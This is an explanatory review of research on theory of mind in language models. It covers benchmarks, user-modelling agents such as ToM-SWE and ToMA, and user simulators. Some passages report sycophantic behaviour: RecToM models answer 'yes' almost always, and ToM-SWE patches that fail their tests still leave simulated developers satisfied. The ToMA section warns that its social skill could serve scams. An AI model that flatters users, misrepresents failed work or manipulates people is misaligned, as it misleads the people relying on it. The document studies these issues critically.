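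For the 2024 published version of his study, Kosinski used 40 new tasks written by a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Pang, Pang and colleagues published a reply, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), asking for more controls against simpler explanations such as learned association. Premack and Woodruff had also considered that explanation for their chimpanzee.

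*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people. Both the models and the people were nearly perfect on the standard false-belief stories, including newly written ones. The GPT models did badly on altered stories like Ullman's, but a separate group of 757 people also failed on half of the alterations. This complicates Ullman's argument, because failing an altered story is weaker evidence against a model than it first seemed.

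Strachan and colleagues also found that a model can answer a question wrongly even when it has made the correct inference. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. GPT-4 usually answered that there wasn't enough information to tell whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, but it was right every time when asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know. Llama 2 had outperformed people on the original question, but further tests suggested that this was because it tended to assume the speaker didn't know.

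Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, examined how a model solves these stories internally, working mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024. They replaced the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between words) at a time and measured how the answer changed. One group of heads signals that a belief no longer matches the world, and a later group uses that signal to retrieve the old or the new location. Largely the same heads respond when a photograph is out of date, or when a copy of a list in Python code keeps its old values after the original changes. Adding the signal from photograph stories to belief stories shifted the answers slightly more than adding the signal from belief stories did.

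This makes it unlikely that the model only recites familiar stories, but it also means much of its success doesn't depend on anything specific to minds. That may be enough for some of an assistant's work. Ana's idea of her four-page report, for example, is much like an old copy of the file. But unlike a copy, people also misread what they see and draw conclusions from it. The ability is also fragile. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o scored 9% on stories the experimenters had selected to be difficult.

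### Predicting a person and acting on the prediction

All these tests check whether a model can answer a question about somebody's mind. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this *literal theory of mind* and define it as predicting what others will do. They distinguish it from *functional theory of mind*, the ability to adapt one's behaviour to another person or agent. People who can predict what others will do can usually adapt to it as well, so someone who expects a friend to be late doesn't arrive early.

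They had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always made the same move. They measured functional theory of mind by the model's average regret:

regret per round = Σ (best reward − actual reward) / number of rounds

A win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so playing at random has a regret of 1. Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 0.05, but its actual regret was 0.97, hardly better than random play. A simple program that learned from past rounds had a regret of 0.08.

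The models in that experiment are old, but other papers have found similar gaps. *SimpleToM* (2024) reports a gap between stating what a character knows and using that information to predict or judge the character's actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the problem the "knowing-doing gap". An assistant with this gap could say, if asked, that Ana hasn't seen her colleague's edits, and still cut her two pages to one.

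### SynchToM

A test for assistants should therefore check both whether the model identifies what the user believes and whether it helps them. SynchToM, from *Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests both in cases where users ask for the wrong thing because they have misunderstood their situation.

The setup is close to the food-truck model. The world is in a true state *s\**, such as the real cause of a software error. The user sees only part of it, an observation *o* such as an error message, and forms a belief *b*, which depends on their background and preferences (their *profile*). They have a stated goal *g* and choose actions that would serve it if their belief were right:

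P(action | b, g) ∝ exp(average of Q(s, action, g) over the states s in b)

Q is how useful an action would be in a given state. The average covers the states that the user considers possible, weighted by how likely they seem, so a user with a false belief can act sensibly and still get nowhere. The assistant sees the observation, the goal and τ, the record of what the user has done and seen so far. It should infer the belief by Bayes' rule:

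P(b | o, g, τ) ∝ P(τ | o, g, b) × P(b | o, g)

If a user keeps checking a setting that is already correct, they probably believe that the setting is the problem. The prior, P(b | o, g), accounts for common misconceptions. These formulas describe an ideal assistant. In the test, a language model just reads the observation, the goal and the record, then writes its estimate of what the user believes, what the user is like and what would solve the problem.

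In one item, an Italian diner at a restaurant is shocked by a pizza with pineapple and ham. The user, who knows little about Italian food culture, mistakes the shock for delight. He compares the pizza with the menu, watches the diner gesture at it, and orders another for the table, and the waiter hesitates. A good assistant has to recognize that the user ordered the pizza because he misread the diner, and explain this to him before helping with the order.

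Ruan and colleagues made 390 such items from existing datasets on software engineering, education, cultural differences and user preferences. They tested 11 models, all from 2025. One of them, Qwen3-32B, also graded all the answers, including its own, against a checklist for each item. The table shows scores from 0 to 100, averaged over the four subjects. "No history" means that the model saw only the observation and the goal. The other columns show results with ten steps of history.

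| Model | Solution, no history | Solution | Belief | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.6 | 72.9 | 69.4 | 50.9 |
| Grok 4 | 45.0 | 71.9 | 68.0 | 52.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 47.0 | 69.0 | 64.7 | 49.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2 | 68.6 | 65.9 | 51.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 37.9 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.8 | 62.8 | 52.6 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0 | 59.5 | 55.4 | 39.9 |
| Ministral 3 (14B) | 27.4 | 57.0 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
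| InternLM3 (8B) | 20.1 | 45.4 | 40.0 | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled) | 19.8 | 45.2 | 44.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.9 | 30.7 | 33.5 | 18.5 |

Interaction history helped every model much more with finding solutions than with inferring the user's beliefs. GPT-5's belief score, for example, rose only from 60.0 to 69.4. A model can also solve a problem without fully understanding the user. MiniMax-M2.1 found solutions about as well as Gemini 3 Pro, although its belief score was nine points lower.

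One cooking item shows how a weaker model goes wrong. A home cook tries to make Chinese hot pot by dissolving sesame paste in boiling water, as if it were a stock cube, and thinks the paste needs more heat or stirring. InternLM3 suggested egg yolk or cornstarch to make the paste dissolve, which was reasonable chemistry but didn't correct the cook's mistake. GPT-5 explained that the paste is a dipping sauce.

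To check whether beliefs matter for solutions, Ruan and colleagues gave three models the user's true belief, true profile or both. Solutions improved with this information and got worse when the models received a belief and profile from another item. The effect is modest, since none of the average changes they plot reaches seven points. Most of the models' remaining errors must have other causes, such as not knowing the remedy.

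They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 6,522 further items, rewarding it for inferring the belief and profile as well as for the solution. With ten steps of history, its average score rose from 52.4 to 55.8 for solutions and from 49.8 to 52.6 for beliefs, but fell from 33.0 to 30.4 for profiles. The largest gain in solutions, from 41.9 to 48.0, was in cultural differences, a subject missing from the training data. But without any history, its solution score in that subject fell from 23.8 to 13.6, which would be a disadvantage with new users. These comparisons are with the same model before this training, so some of the gain may come from practice with this kind of item rather than from tracking beliefs.

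A language model invented the users' beliefs and wrote the histories to fit them, so the histories may reveal those beliefs more clearly than real people's would. Ruan and colleagues had another model rate each item and rejected those below 4 out of 5. The remaining histories averaged between 4.01 and 4.04 for realism, barely above the minimum. The grading is also approximate. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B gave identical grades for 72% of the beliefs but only 50% of the solutions, although their grades were usually within a point of each other.

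### Why UserHarness scores higher

Three months later, *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) reported scores of up to 95.94% on the five older sets of theory-of-mind questions on which AutoToM had scored 82.4%. The method, also called UserHarness, has the model go through a story step by step and record, for each character, what is true, what the character could observe, what they therefore believe, and what they do given that belief and their goal. Under its rules, a character who sees a change updates their belief, one who doesn't see it keeps the old belief, and a message affects only those who receive it. Maxi sees the chocolate go into the cupboard and doesn't see it move, so his recorded belief remains "cupboard". The system then rejects every answer that conflicts with the record.

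With this procedure, it hardly matters which model does the work. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, averaged 92.3%, less than four points below the best result, which came from Claude Opus. Qian and colleagues then removed the language model altogether and let a program apply fixed rules to the text:

| Question set | GPT-5.4 alone | Rules alone | UserHarness with Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
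| ToMi | 79.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BigToM | 86.9 | 6.8 | 95.4 |
| MMToM-QA | 48.7 | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| MuMA-ToM | 75.7 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Hi-ToM | 72.1 | 86.4 | 87.1 |
| Average | 72.6 | 75.6 | 95.3 |

On four of the five sets, a program with no language model did better than GPT-5.4 alone. Qian and colleagues had adjusted the program's rules while looking at the test questions, though not the answers, so it would probably do worse on new stories. But a high score on a set is poor evidence of understanding people if rules can answer nearly every question in it, a concern Qian and colleagues also raise.

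Low scores on these sets are hard to interpret too. Qwen3-14B got only 6.2% on ToMi when it answered directly, but *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, an older model half the size. The most likely explanation is that the researchers posed the questions or scored the answers differently. If so, UserHarness's improvement over direct answers is partly an improvement over a bad format.

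UserHarness's 95.94% on the older sets and GPT-5's 72.9% on SynchToM don't show that UserHarness understands users better. SynchToM scores free-form answers, while the older sets have fixed answers. The more important difference is how the false beliefs arise. In the older stories, people are mostly wrong because they missed something, whereas the user in the pizza restaurant saw the diner's reaction clearly and misread it. A rule that people believe what they observe doesn't help there, because predicting his belief requires knowing how a person with his background would interpret a raised voice. Assistants will meet both kinds of mistake. Recording what Ana has seen is a sensible way to handle the first kind, and it needs only a small model.

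### From mental states to what happens next

Predicting what a person will do is the middle step between naming their mental state and acting on it. Two sets of questions based on real conversations test this step, and most models do much worse on it.

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tests models on counselling sessions, emotional support chats and attempts to persuade people to donate to charity. In the first task, a model is given part of a conversation and picks the right description of one speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the second, it is given only the descriptions and picks which of four continuations followed. GPT-5 was right 93–95% of the time on the first task and 15–17% on the second, where guessing would score 25%. Of the 14 models, only Gemini 3 Pro did well on both, with 98–99% and 80–87%. Yadav and colleagues call the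 second task functional theory of mind, but under Riemer and colleagues' definition it would count as literal theory of mind, because the model predicts what somebody else will do and doesn't have to adapt its own behaviour.

Random guessing would get 25% right, so where GPT-5 scored lower, something must have drawn it to the wrong answers. GPT-4o wrote the three false continuations, while the true one came from a real conversation. Machine-written text that closely matches a description may look like a better fit than what a person actually said. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that traces of GPT-4o's style may remain. When they replaced the false continuations with pieces of unrelated conversations, GPT-5 scored 62–95%, although a model can rule those out by topic alone.

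The second task is solvable, at least for specialists. A professional counsellor got all 20 items in a sample right, and a co-author with experience of coding such dialogues got 80%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's written reasoning, with the answer letters masked, raised the score of a much weaker model, Mistral 24B, from 6% to 60%, while GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. On the first task, untrained people scored only 24–32%. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the effort of reading long, specialized conversations. The low scores could also mean that the descriptions treated as correct, which a language model wrote, are easier for other language models to recognize than for people.

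*RecToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) uses 336 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. The table shows selected results in per cent. Guessing scores so low in the third row because several answers can be right at once.

| Question | Guessing | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the seeker likely to watch this film? | 50 | 92 | 98 |
| What does the recommender think the seeker's attitude is? | 14 | 75 | 97 |
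| What will the recommender do next? | 3 | 24 | 87 |
| Would this strategy by the recommender work? | 50 | 34 | 96 |

GPT-4o got its score in the last row by answering "yes" 95% of the time. Li and colleagues' figures imply that the right answer was "no" in about two thirds of cases, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored a little under a third. The other four models had the same habit, which Li and colleagues attribute to sycophancy. Whatever the cause, this row shows how readily the models agree and is weak evidence of how well they can judge a strategy. The third row is better evidence of a gap between models and people, because agreeing doesn't help there and people do far better. However, the five models were modest ones from 2024 and 2025.

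### Preferences hidden in long chat histories

An assistant also has to track a user's preferences. Suppose a user mentions in March that she doesn't fly, and in June asks for help planning a holiday in Greece. The assistant has to find the remark among months of other conversations and apply it without a reminder. PrefEval (2025) tests this. *PGMem* (2026) describes PrefEval as a test of whether models infer, retain and follow preferences over a long context. SynchToM's items about preferences come from PrefEval.

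In PersonaMem, also from 2025, users' preferences change over time. According to *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026), it has 20 simulated users, with histories of 10 to 60 sessions on subjects such as food, travel and therapy. The longest histories have about a million tokens. The model has to choose the reply that suits the user's current preferences. If the user in the example started flying again in May, a plan with only trains and ferries would be wrong.

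In both sets, users state at least some preferences outright. PersonaMem-v2, by contrast, covers 1,000 simulated people and more than 20,000 preferences that the target user never states, according to *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026). The model has to infer them from scattered choices, reactions and habits. For example, it might have to infer that someone avoids planes from two long train journeys and a question about ferry times. ImplexConv, a separate set that *PGMem* also describes, includes cases in which a new situation conflicts with an established trait, as when a keen runner breaks a leg.

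Wang and colleagues published scores on three of these tests in September 2026. The PersonaMem questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. For PrefEval, the models either chose a suitable reply or wrote their own.

| Model | Released | PersonaMem | PersonaMem-v2 | PrefEval, choosing | PrefEval, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 61.5 | 49.2 | 99.3 | 90.8 |
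| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48.6 | 37.3 | 84.6 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 49.9 | 32.0 | 62.0 | 23.4 |

The knowing-doing gap also appears here. GPT-4o-mini could recognize a reply that respected the user's preference 85% of the time but wrote one only 21% of the time. Most of this gap had closed in GPT-5-mini, which is a year newer. But GPT-5-mini still struggled with unstated preferences, answering fewer than half of the PersonaMem-v2 questions correctly. These are small models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

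The scores also depend on the kind of test, so a developer who checks only one could choose the wrong method. When Wang and colleagues applied HumanLM, a method for simulating users, to Qwen2.5-7B, the model's score for writing replies on PrefEval rose from 23.4 to 43.6, but its PersonaMem score fell from 49.9 to 38.1. Mem0, an add-on that stores and retrieves memories, raised Qwen's scores on both PersonaMem tests, to 54.3 and 39.8.

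### Learning from a teacher that knows the user's mind

One reason models are bad at tracking users' beliefs and preferences is a lack of good training examples. Public chat logs contain what users wrote, but not what they believed or wanted, so nobody can tell which replies were right for them. Wang and colleagues address this by simulating users. Their system, Mind2Dialogue, keeps a written record of each user's state, including lasting values, unresolved goals, current worries and trust in the assistant. At each turn, one step updates the record and another uses it to write the user's message. A third step, called the Oracle, reads the same record and writes the assistant's reply. A student model is then trained to produce the Oracle's replies from the conversation alone.

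The student can't copy the Oracle exactly, because different states of mind can lead to the same conversation. If *x* is the conversation, *s* the hidden state and *y* the reply, the best it can do is

P(y | x) = Σ P(s | x) × P(y | x, s)

Suppose that, of the simulated users who write "make it shorter" after a certain history, 70% will read the text aloud and 30% want to keep every fact. The Oracle writes a three-sentence version for the first group and a more careful one for the second. A perfectly trained student would then write the three-sentence version 70% of the time and the careful one 30% of the time. It would have learned the right probabilities without ever seeing a state of mind, much as MindZero did from actions. But it would be right more often if it always wrote the likelier version, and in many cases it would do better to ask. The Oracle has little reason to ask because it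 already knows the answer, so the student probably sees few examples of good questions. Wang and colleagues name drawing out real users' intentions as future work.

They trained three small open models on 8,244 examples, of which 3,312 came from the conversations and the rest were questions and answers about the simulated users. The table shows the gains in percentage points. In the BigToM columns, a story counts as correct only if the model got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right.

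| Model | PrefEval, writing | PersonaMem-v2 | BigToM, beliefs | BigToM, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +33.4 | +10.0 | +13.0 | +7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +40.9 | +13.6 | +24.8 | +17.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +26.6 | +10.2 | −8.2 | −7.0 |

Training raised Qwen's scores to 56.8 on PrefEval and 42.0 on PersonaMem-v2, still below GPT-5-mini's on both. These comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from the Oracle's inside knowledge and how much from training on thousands of well-chosen examples. The users in the tests are also simulated, like those in the training data, and methods that worked with simulated users have often worked less well with real ones.

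OLMo became better at serving preferences but worse at reasoning about beliefs, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other. Wang and colleagues found a similar split in Llama between choosing replies and writing them. Training it only on questions and answers about users raised its score for choosing replies on PersonaMem-v2 from 23.9 to 38.6, but slightly lowered its score for writing them on PrefEval, from 24.5 to 22.7. Training it only on conversations raised the writing score to 66.0 and left the choosing score almost unchanged at 24.8.

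## A coding assistant that keeps a model of its developer

An assistant can also learn about its user without further training if a second model keeps notes on the user and advises the first. In *TOM-SWE* (2025; published at ICML 2026), Zhou, Chen and colleagues built such a system for programmers. One agent reads and edits files, runs tests and talks to the developer. The other models the developer and advises the coding agent when asked. The coding agent therefore doesn't need months of old conversations in its context. A team can also choose a different model for each job, or run the user-modelling agent on the developer's own machine.

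### Three layers of memory

The user-modelling agent keeps its memory in three layers. The bottom layer is the complete record of every session. The middle layer contains a short analysis of each session, covering what the developer was trying to do, how they seemed to feel and what preferences their messages revealed. The top layer is a single profile of the developer. One example describes a senior backend developer who prefers TypeScript, likes concise answers, wants all questions asked at the start and writes tests first.

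The assistant keeps both a written profile of its developer and a raw log of their sessions, so it can go back to the original session if a summary leaves something out. It records only coding sessions, whereas some other systems observe everything on a person's screen.

During a session, ToM-SWE's coding agent can consult the user-modelling agent, which draws on this memory. After the session, the user-modelling agent analyses what happened and revises the profile.

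### A vague request, step by step

Zhou, Chen and colleagues give the example of a developer who types "implement a web scraper" (a program that collects data from web pages). Python programmers can fetch pages with the requests library or the httpx library, and the developer doesn't specify which to use. Suppose this developer once complained when an agent used requests.

The coding agent sends a question about the developer's preferences, along with the session so far. The user-modelling agent already has the overall profile in its context, but if the profile doesn't mention a library, this agent can search the lower layers by keyword and read the sessions that match best, taking up to three such steps. It finds the complaint and replies with a suggestion, such as using httpx, writing the tests first and asking any questions now, and states how confident it is. The coding agent adds the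 reply to its context and starts work.

When the session ends, the user-modelling agent adds the preference for httpx to the profile, so it won't need to search next time. But it may have misinterpreted the complaint. If the developer needed httpx for only one client's project, the profile now contains a preference they don't have. Ryan and colleagues describe this problem of preference attribution.

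"Theory of mind" is too broad a term for what the system stores. The published examples of its notes contain goals, moods and preferences, but not beliefs. If a developer wrongly thinks a bug is in the login page, the agent would have to infer the mistake from the current session, because a profile of the developer's habits won't reveal it.

### A benchmark with 15 simulated developers

To test the system, Zhou, Chen and colleagues collected 453 sessions from consenting developers on OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. They derived 15 developer profiles from these sessions. Each profile combines a style of interaction with coding habits chosen from 75 that recurred in the sessions, such as writing descriptive commit messages. Each also has a history of 20 sessions by one developer, whose messages GPT-5 rewrote to fit the profile, for example by shortening them if the profile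 called for brief exchanges.

The tasks were 500 issues from SWE-bench, a collection of problems reported in real software projects, with tests that check each solution. For each issue, a simulator based on GPT-5 played one of the developers and turned the detailed issue into a casual opening request. This makes the tasks more realistic, since *RealSWE* (2026) reports that real requests to coding agents are typically far shorter and less structured than benchmark issues. The agent could then ask the simulated developer questions, but some of the developers were difficult. One usually answered in under 15 words, replied only to the first of several questions, and ignored questions asked after work had started.

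The ICML abstract of *TOM-SWE* reports that the system solved 59.7% of the tasks, compared with 18.1% for the standard OpenHands agent, which has no user model. The main text of the preprint gives 57.4% and 13.5%, with Claude Sonnet 4 writing the code. The gain is more than 40 percentage points in both versions.

The history probably helps by showing the agent how to get information from the developer, since knowing that someone likes descriptive commit messages doesn't help fix a bug. For example, an agent that knows it will get only one answer can ask its most important question first. Some of this large gain may have nothing to do with history. On Ambiguous SWE-bench, where the agent starts with an incomplete issue and has no record of the user, adding the user-modelling agent still raised the share of solved tasks from 51.9% to 63.4%. A second opinion on a vague request seems to help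 even when the agent giving it knows nothing about the person. The user-modelling agent's instructions also include a special case for analysing GitHub issues, which make up both benchmarks.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the adviser, the advice cost $0.17 per session, compared with $1.08 for the coding agent. Using GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, reduced the cost of advice to $0.02, and the system still solved 38.0% of a sample of 100 tasks.

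### Summaries compared with raw history

Zhou, Chen and colleagues also tested a single coding agent that could search the raw sessions itself. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this lowered the share of solved tasks from 18.7% to 14.4%. The simulated developers also rated each session from 1 to 5:

| Model writing the code | No history | Raw history | ToM-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.26 | 2.32 | 3.29 |
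| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.62 |
| Qwen3 | 2.48 | 2.54 | 3.24 |

Zhou, Chen and colleagues conclude that an agent has to reason about past interactions, and that retrieving them has limited benefit. This is plausible because an old session is mostly code and error messages from a different problem, and an agent trying to fix a bug can easily miss the one useful remark. A summary written beforehand separates that remark from the rest.

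However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of summarising, because ToM-SWE also adds a second agent. That agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 in all these tests, so the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had help from a newer model as well as from the summaries. A better test would give the single coding agent the written profile, or give the user-modelling agent only the raw sessions. Raw history did help with Claude Sonnet 4, producing about half of ToM-SWE's gain in satisfaction.

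### Failed tasks with satisfied users

Simulated developers sometimes gave high ratings (at least 3.5) to work that failed the tests. When Claude Sonnet 4 used ToM-SWE, they did so for 21.5% of its failed tasks, compared with 8.8% without a user model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 19.3% and 3.7%.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues take this to mean that satisfaction depends on more than solving the task. An agent can make useful progress and communicate well without finishing. One simulated developer praised a failed attempt because the agent had asked for all the key details at the start. In the customer-service study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, human participants also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic check, and said that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures were successful. The check was strict and may have been wrong in some of these cases.

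A less favourable reading is that the user model helped the agent please the developer. Another simulated developer described a patch that failed the tests as a "precise fix with minimal back-and-forth". A real developer who believed this might release broken code, and would be worse off than one who was annoyed and checked the patch. We can't tell from the ratings which reading is right, because that depends on whether the developer would have realized the task had failed.

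Zhou, Chen and colleagues reviewed 30 of the satisfaction scores by hand and found that human ratings agreed well with the simulator's, with a correlation of 0.86. This supports using the simulator to judge whether a session suited a written profile, but it is weaker evidence of how a developer who had to use the code would feel.

### How realistic the simulated developers are

Zhou, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can know too much, remember almost everything and comply too readily. Their own simulator saw the full issue and extra hints, so it could give informed answers to most questions. A real developer who writes "the chart looks wrong" may not know why. The simulator's knowledge affects the comparison between agents because it helps most when an agent asks good questions, which is one of the things the user model is for.

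*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) shows how a simulator's knowledge can change its reactions. Huang took real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said, and had language models write the user's next message. The table shows the percentage of the time that real users and a simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back. Another model judged whether the assistant's position was correct.

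| The assistant | Its position was | Real users | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user | correct | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Challenged the user | incorrect | 23.8 | 48.8 |
| Endorsed the user's claim | correct | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Endorsed the user's claim | incorrect | 12.2 | 58.1 |

Real users mostly objected when the assistant disagreed with them, whereas the simulator mostly objected when the assistant was wrong, even if the assistant agreed with the user it was playing. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant endorsed part of the argument. The real user repeated the argument, while the simulator refuted it. In a coding session, a simulator like this would steer a mistaken agent back to the right solution more often than a real developer could.

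This fault varies between models. Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement much as people do, but pushed back far too often overall. Huang didn't test GPT-5, the model behind ToM-SWE's simulated developers. The GPT-6 Luna simulator did about a quarter less fact-checking when it was told to use only knowledge the user had shown. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) argues for structural limits on what a simulator knows, because a role description alone doesn't limit its knowledge.

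Most of Huang's simulators objected more than people did, so simulators aren't always too compliant. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that their simulated customers were too cooperative, but they warn that this may not extend to coding, which needs its own comparison with real users.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Users corrected the coding agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. *UserSWE* (2026) analysed 20,859 sessions with a commercial assistant and found that a developer's style shifts from turn to turn. ToM-SWE's simulated developers are easier to learn than real people because each keeps one style and GPT-5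 had edited their histories to match it.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compared simulators of users with what real users had written in 89 recorded coding sessions. A simulator given a list of the user's goals scored only 26 out of 100 for similarity to the real replies, and in 77.5% of its sessions it made a request earlier than the real user had. The paper's own simulator, which also tracked what had led the user to raise each request, scored 49 and made requests too early in 33.1% of sessions. Real users often find out what they want by seeing what the agent does, and a simulator that is given every goal at the start removes this difficulty.

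Some evidence also favours simulators. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared real users with simulated ones that followed scripts based on real sessions. They mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a simulated user can seem human and still react unrealistically. When Kim and colleagues tested simulators of this type with new agents, the simulated user passively went along with the agent at least once in 96% of sessions. The scripts had no suitable reply when an agent did something new.

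The choice of simulator can change which agent scores higher. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved more tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 when Opus 4.7 played the user (25.3% against 22.7%), but fewer when GPT-5.5 played the user (24.0% against 30.7%). These shifts are much smaller than ToM-SWE's gain of over 40 points, so the user model probably helps, but real developers shouldn't expect it to triple the number of solved tasks.

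### Three weeks with 17 developers

Zhou, Chen and colleagues also tested ToM-SWE with 17 professional developers who already used OpenHands. The developers used ToM-SWE for their own work over three weeks, in 209 sessions. The user-modelling agent made 174 suggestions, and the developers accepted 74.1% of them unchanged and another 12.1% after making changes. The abstract's claim that participants found the system useful 86% of the time comes from these figures.

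The study had no control group, so it doesn't show that the developers worked faster or produced better code than they would have without the suggestions. The high acceptance rate also doesn't show that the suggestions were personal. Developers valued the suggestion "Please add pytest for the new function", for example, but many programmers would accept a suggestion to add a test from anyone. Measuring how much the profile contributed would require giving some developers suggestions based on somebody else's profile. The evaluation of PReF also lacked this comparison.

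One better measure is the share of an agent's code that the developer finally saves to the project, which Baumann and colleagues found was 59.4% on average. A future trial could turn the user model on for a random half of sessions and test whether developers keep more of the code and push back less.

The suggestions worked best when a request was somewhat vague but had enough technical context, such as one to convert a named part of a program to a different format. Success dropped sharply when developers gave no context. In a sample of 50 suggestions, the agent typically stated 90–95% confidence in the successful ones and often less, around 70%, in the unsuccessful ones. So when its confidence is low, the agent could ask the developer a question instead of making a generic suggestion.

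OpenHands now offers the user-modelling agent as an optional tool. Its documentation page, *Theory of Mind (TOM) Agent*, says the tool can work out what a user means by "Make it better", though the field study gives reason to doubt this when there is little context. The tool stores the profile in a folder on the developer's computer, and the documentation advises checking the folder occasionally to see what the agent has learned. Although the profile is stored locally, the tool in the documentation's example uses the same online language model as the coding agent, so the company that runs the model would receive the notes the tool consults.

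### ToMA

ToM-SWE consults its user model only when the coding agent requests it. By contrast, the dialogue agent ToMA describes its own state of mind before each utterance, along with what it thinks the other person believes, wants, intends, feels or knows. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested ToMA in simulated social situations, such as two friends camping in the cold with one blanket, which one wants to share and the other wants to keep.

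ToMA learns from simulations of how a conversation might continue. At a given point, the model writes two descriptions of the mental states and two possible remarks for each description. A simulation continues the conversation from each of the four remarks for up to four more turns, and another model scores how well each side achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. The model is then trained on the descriptions and remarks with an average score of at least 9, or on the best available if none scores that high. The table shows the goal scores on 450 test conversations, in which both speakers used the same model.

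| Model | Untrained | Told to write mental states | Trained on remarks only | ToMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.25 | 5.93 | 6.60 | 6.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.26 | 7.30 | 7.43 | 7.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.11 | 6.67 | 6.88 | 7.48 |

Writing down mental states helped two of the three models even without training. For the smallest model, though, most of ToMA's gain came from training on successful remarks, and adding the mental states contributed only 0.24 points. The mental states had a larger effect on the relationship between the speakers. Llama's relationship score, on a scale from −5 to 5, was 1.28 after training on remarks alone and 2.37 with ToMA.

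These results don't show that ToMA understands its partner correctly. Hwang and colleagues say they look for mental states that are useful for reaching a goal, not the true ones. If a false description of the partner leads to a successful conversation, it becomes a training example. The tests of ToM-SWE have a similar limitation, because they measure solved tasks, satisfaction and accepted suggestions but don't check whether the profile is accurate. Developers who use ToM-SWE can at least read and correct their profiles. ToMA talks with language models and starts each conversation without a history of earlier ones.

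ToMA's goals can also conflict with its partner's. Its training rewards outcomes good for both sides, and its partners often did better as a result. But its gains over the untrained model were larger in conflicts, where one side's success comes at the other's expense. Hwang and colleagues warn that the same ability could be used for scams or political persuasion.

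## Observing everything a person does on a computer

If ToM-SWE also had access to a developer's email, calendar and web searches, it could detect that a deadline had moved or that another project was taking up the developer's week. In 1993, long before language models could read a screen, researchers at Microsoft started trying to help people by watching how they used software.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

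*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype that monitored people using Excel and inferred whether they needed help, and with what. Before building it, the researchers tested whether human experts could do the same. People worked on spreadsheet tasks while an expert in another room watched a copy of their screen and typed advice, which the participants believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but found it difficult and were usually unsure.

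When an expert gave bad advice, participants took it seriously and began experimenting with the features it mentioned. The expert then saw them using those features, concluded that the guess had been right, and gave more advice in the same direction. An assistant that shows Ben only short answers can make the same mistake. With practice, the experts gave less advice and made it conditional ("if you are trying to do x").

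The prototype calculated probabilities for about 40 kinds of problem. Its evidence included searching through several menus, undoing an action, and pausing after a burst of activity. A pause can mean that someone is stuck or that a colleague has walked in, so the model included distraction as another possible explanation. It gave less weight to older actions. The system also kept a lasting record of which tasks the user had completed and which help topics they had read. It offered help when the probability that the user wanted it passed a threshold, which the user could adjust with an on-screen "volume control". If the user ignored the offer, the window displayed an apology and closed.

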